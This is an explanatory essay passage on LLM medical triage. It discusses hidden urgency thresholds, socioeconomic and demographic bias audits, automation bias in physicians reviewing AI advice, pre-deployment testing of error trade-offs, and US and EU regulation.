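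A hidden threshold may also differ between patients. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Only one added sentence varied. It described the patient's insurance, work or housing, or gave only a US ZIP code. The models had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

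Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the emergency department in 23% of its answers to a patient from "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73% of those to one in public housing, though its average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of the privately insured patients and all of the uninsured ones to the emergency department. Wong reports that all three models favoured poorer patients in this way. The evidence for GPT-5.4-mini is weak, however, because its rates ranged only from 87% to 100%, and the lowest was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance.

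Changing only the ZIP code affected Gemini's choices. It chose the emergency department in 75.1% of answers for low-income areas and 63.7% for high-income ones, and the rate was higher for the low-income area in all six pairs. None of its 2,100 answers mentioned income, cost or location. The other two models showed no reliable effect.

Gemini seems to have judged the danger to be the same but applied a different threshold. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since "See a doctor this week" is worth little to someone who can't get an appointment. Going to hospital may therefore have a higher utility for an uninsured patient. Wong accepts this but objects that a ZIP code describes an area rather than a person, and that patients can't correct an assumption they never see. Wong also argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the patient's income, so the fault is that Gemini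 sent too few people from wealthy areas to hospital. That last argument rests on Wong's own reading of the case, since no panel of doctors set a correct answer. The study also covers only one set of symptoms, with 30 answers per model for each description of insurance, work or housing.

Telling the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address helped unevenly. It removed the 37-point spread in Claude's answers and cut Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 points to 5.8, but Gemini's gap grew in one of the six pairs of areas.

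### Race, sex and the noise floor

Young and Matthews found no comparable effect of race or sex on pain treatment. They wrote six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine, and added 50 written by clinicians. Each case appeared with a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others conveyed them only through a name. They compared the results for each patient with those for a white man with the same case, using the same random seed, the number that fixes the random part of a model's reply.

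None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the two studies remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the correction covered only the comparisons within a single model, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients. Every difference in pain severity was less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too small to matter. The results for opioids are less conclusive, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

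Their method also accounts for a model changing its answer when the prompt stays the same. Researchers often overlook this when they change a patient's gender or race and count how many answers change. Young and Matthews call the rate of change on identical prompts the *noise floor*. They cite a measurement in which one clinical system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, ranging from 2.2% for intensive care decisions to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. In their own earlier triage audit, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The 9.9% could be mostly noise, but the 43.8% is hard to explain that way. Even a high rate doesn't establish discrimination, since changes in opposite directions may cancel out.

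Other audits that Young and Matthews summarise suggest that social details and choice of words affect triage more consistently than race does. In one, stigmatising language in a description moved the models towards less aggressive care, and stronger language moved them further. In another, which used patients' actual outcomes, a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. That result needn't contradict Wong's, because the uninsured patients in Wong's test received more urgent care.

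These audits mostly measure actions or severity ratings. Researchers could also ask the model for the probability of an emergency, using a separate conversation for each version of the patient, to find out whether the patient's identity changes the model's belief or its threshold for acting. If the probability changes when nothing medically relevant has, the model's belief is biased. If only the action changes, the model is weighing the errors differently for different people.

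### Would a doctor catch the error?

The usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the model's advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

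About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The right diagnosis was put first by 90.5% of physicians with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of those with flawed ones.

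Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points if the physicians did equally well on the rest. This is a large effect for people trained to be sceptical. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Errors in half of all cases is also an unusually high rate, and physicians who used such a tool for months might learn to distrust it.

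Long experience only partly protects specialists from wrong suggestions by an AI they trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The product was simulated and wasn't a language model.

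Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. Clinicians followed that advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all consultations, and rejected it in the rest, so their judgment was a useful but far from complete protection. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result of the advice.

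### Review that works better

Doctors do better with help deciding which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

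The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial doesn't show whether the ratings would still help after months of routine use. But the result suggests that directing doctors' attention to doubtful cases, and not only telling them to be careful, can improve review.

The way a system presents its advice also affects how closely clinicians check it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. With an ordinary chat window, the clinicians tended to scan the reply for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They examined the reasoning more critically when the researchers laid it out visually. They also disliked probabilistic language, which is a problem for any plan to show them a probability and a cost ratio.

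Both of Qazi's trials used medical mistakes that a careful reader could find in a single case. A badly placed threshold produces no such mistake, so a reviewer who disagrees with the advice may see only a difference of opinion about one patient. The traffic lights might not help either, because the three rating models will show green if they share ChatGPT's default trade-off.

A hospital is more likely to discover the problem if it counts both kinds of error separately, as the reviewing doctors did in Utah's refill pilot. The two counts show which error the system makes more often, which an overall agreement rate can't. For triage, a hospital would also need to follow up the patients whom the system kept at home, because a list of referrals doesn't include the emergencies that the system missed.

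### Testing before deployment

Yamin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the whole trade-off curve, not just performance at a model's default setting. Performance at the default alone can make a model that would follow a stated ratio well look unsafe because its default is poor, or make a model that ignores stated ratios look good because its default happens to suit the evaluator. Evaluators should still mark the default on the curve, since that is how the model will behave when nobody gives it a ratio.

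The next test is whether the model responds to a stated ratio when the instruction is worded in different ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests check the direction and order of the changes but not their size. A hospital should also check the size, for example by asking for a ratio of 10:1 and inferring the ratio the model used from its choices. If that ratio is 3:1, the model has moved in the right direction but is still unsuitable.

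This test differs from a simpler one, which scores the same answers under different penalties. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) covers triage in Nigerian primary care, where the model must refer the patient immediately, refer them later the same day, or treat them on the spot. The benchmark scores the answers under three sets of penalties. In the set that puts emergencies first, the penalty for treating a patient on the spot who needs immediate referral is 50. In the set for a health system whose hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for immediately referring a patient who could have been treated on the spot is 8, and the penalty for missing an emergency is lower than in the first set. The scores show which model's decisions suit which setting. But every model gets an identical prompt, so the scores don't show whether any model would change its decisions if told the penalties.

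Repeated runs and small changes to the case would show how stable the decisions are. The changes should include rewordings of the costs, different names for the patient, and details that imply social information, such as a ZIP code. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for an effect of race. They also recommend reporting the noise floor and testing every configuration that will be used.

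Test cases should sometimes leave out the decisive detail, because real patients do. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in which language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of complete written cases. When people described the same problems to the models in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and these people did no better than a control group without the models. A trade-off curve drawn from complete cases could therefore be far too optimistic for a consumer chatbot.

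A hospital can use these results to calculate net benefit for its own patients. It needs the catch rate, the false-alarm rate, the local share of emergencies, and the range of ratios that its staff and patients consider reasonable. The catch rate is usually the hardest to measure. If a system catches 94 of 100 emergencies, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. If 5% of contacts are emergencies, the hospital has to review about 2,000 contacts to find 100 emergencies. It can save effort by collecting extra emergencies for the test and using the true local share in the formula, provided the extra cases are typical.

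The hospital should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its reasoning level or its standing instructions. Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes a change in behavior easier to detect, because differences between patients no longer obscure it.

### What American and European law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

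The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends a plain description of the software's logic, data and validation results. Neither the statute nor the guidance lists how heavily the software weighs one error against the other as something a company must disclose, though one could argue that this is part of the "basis" for a recommendation, since a doctor can't check the advice without it.

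Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion, and the agency can regulate it as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Companies that seek approval for a diagnostic device normally report its catch rate and false-alarm rate. These figures show the device's operating point, which most chatbot users can't see, but not whether anyone chose that point or which ratio it was meant to reflect.

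The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. After an amendment in 2026, the main duties start in December 2027 for the triage systems and August 2028 for AI in those devices.

Several of these duties nearly address the problem. Under Article 14, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs the developer made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. However, that documentation is for regulators and certification bodies, and Annex IV doesn't specifically require it to cover the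 trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

Neither the American guidance nor the EU Act expressly requires a company to disclose how its system weighs a missed emergency against a false alarm. The European duty to declare accuracy could mislead users. In the example of 100,000 contacts, a company could truthfully declare 87.9% accuracy for the system that misses more than half of all emergencies, but only 73.1% for the one that misses 6%.

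Both regimes also depend heavily on what the developer intends the product to do. A company that describes its chatbot as a source of general health information may escape the strictest duties, even if people ask it whether to call an ambulance. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring the developer of any system that gives such advice to publish the system's catch rate, its false-alarm rate and the cost ratio it is meant to apply. Patients are unlikely to read these figures, but researchers and hospitals could use them to check whether the system does what its developer claims.
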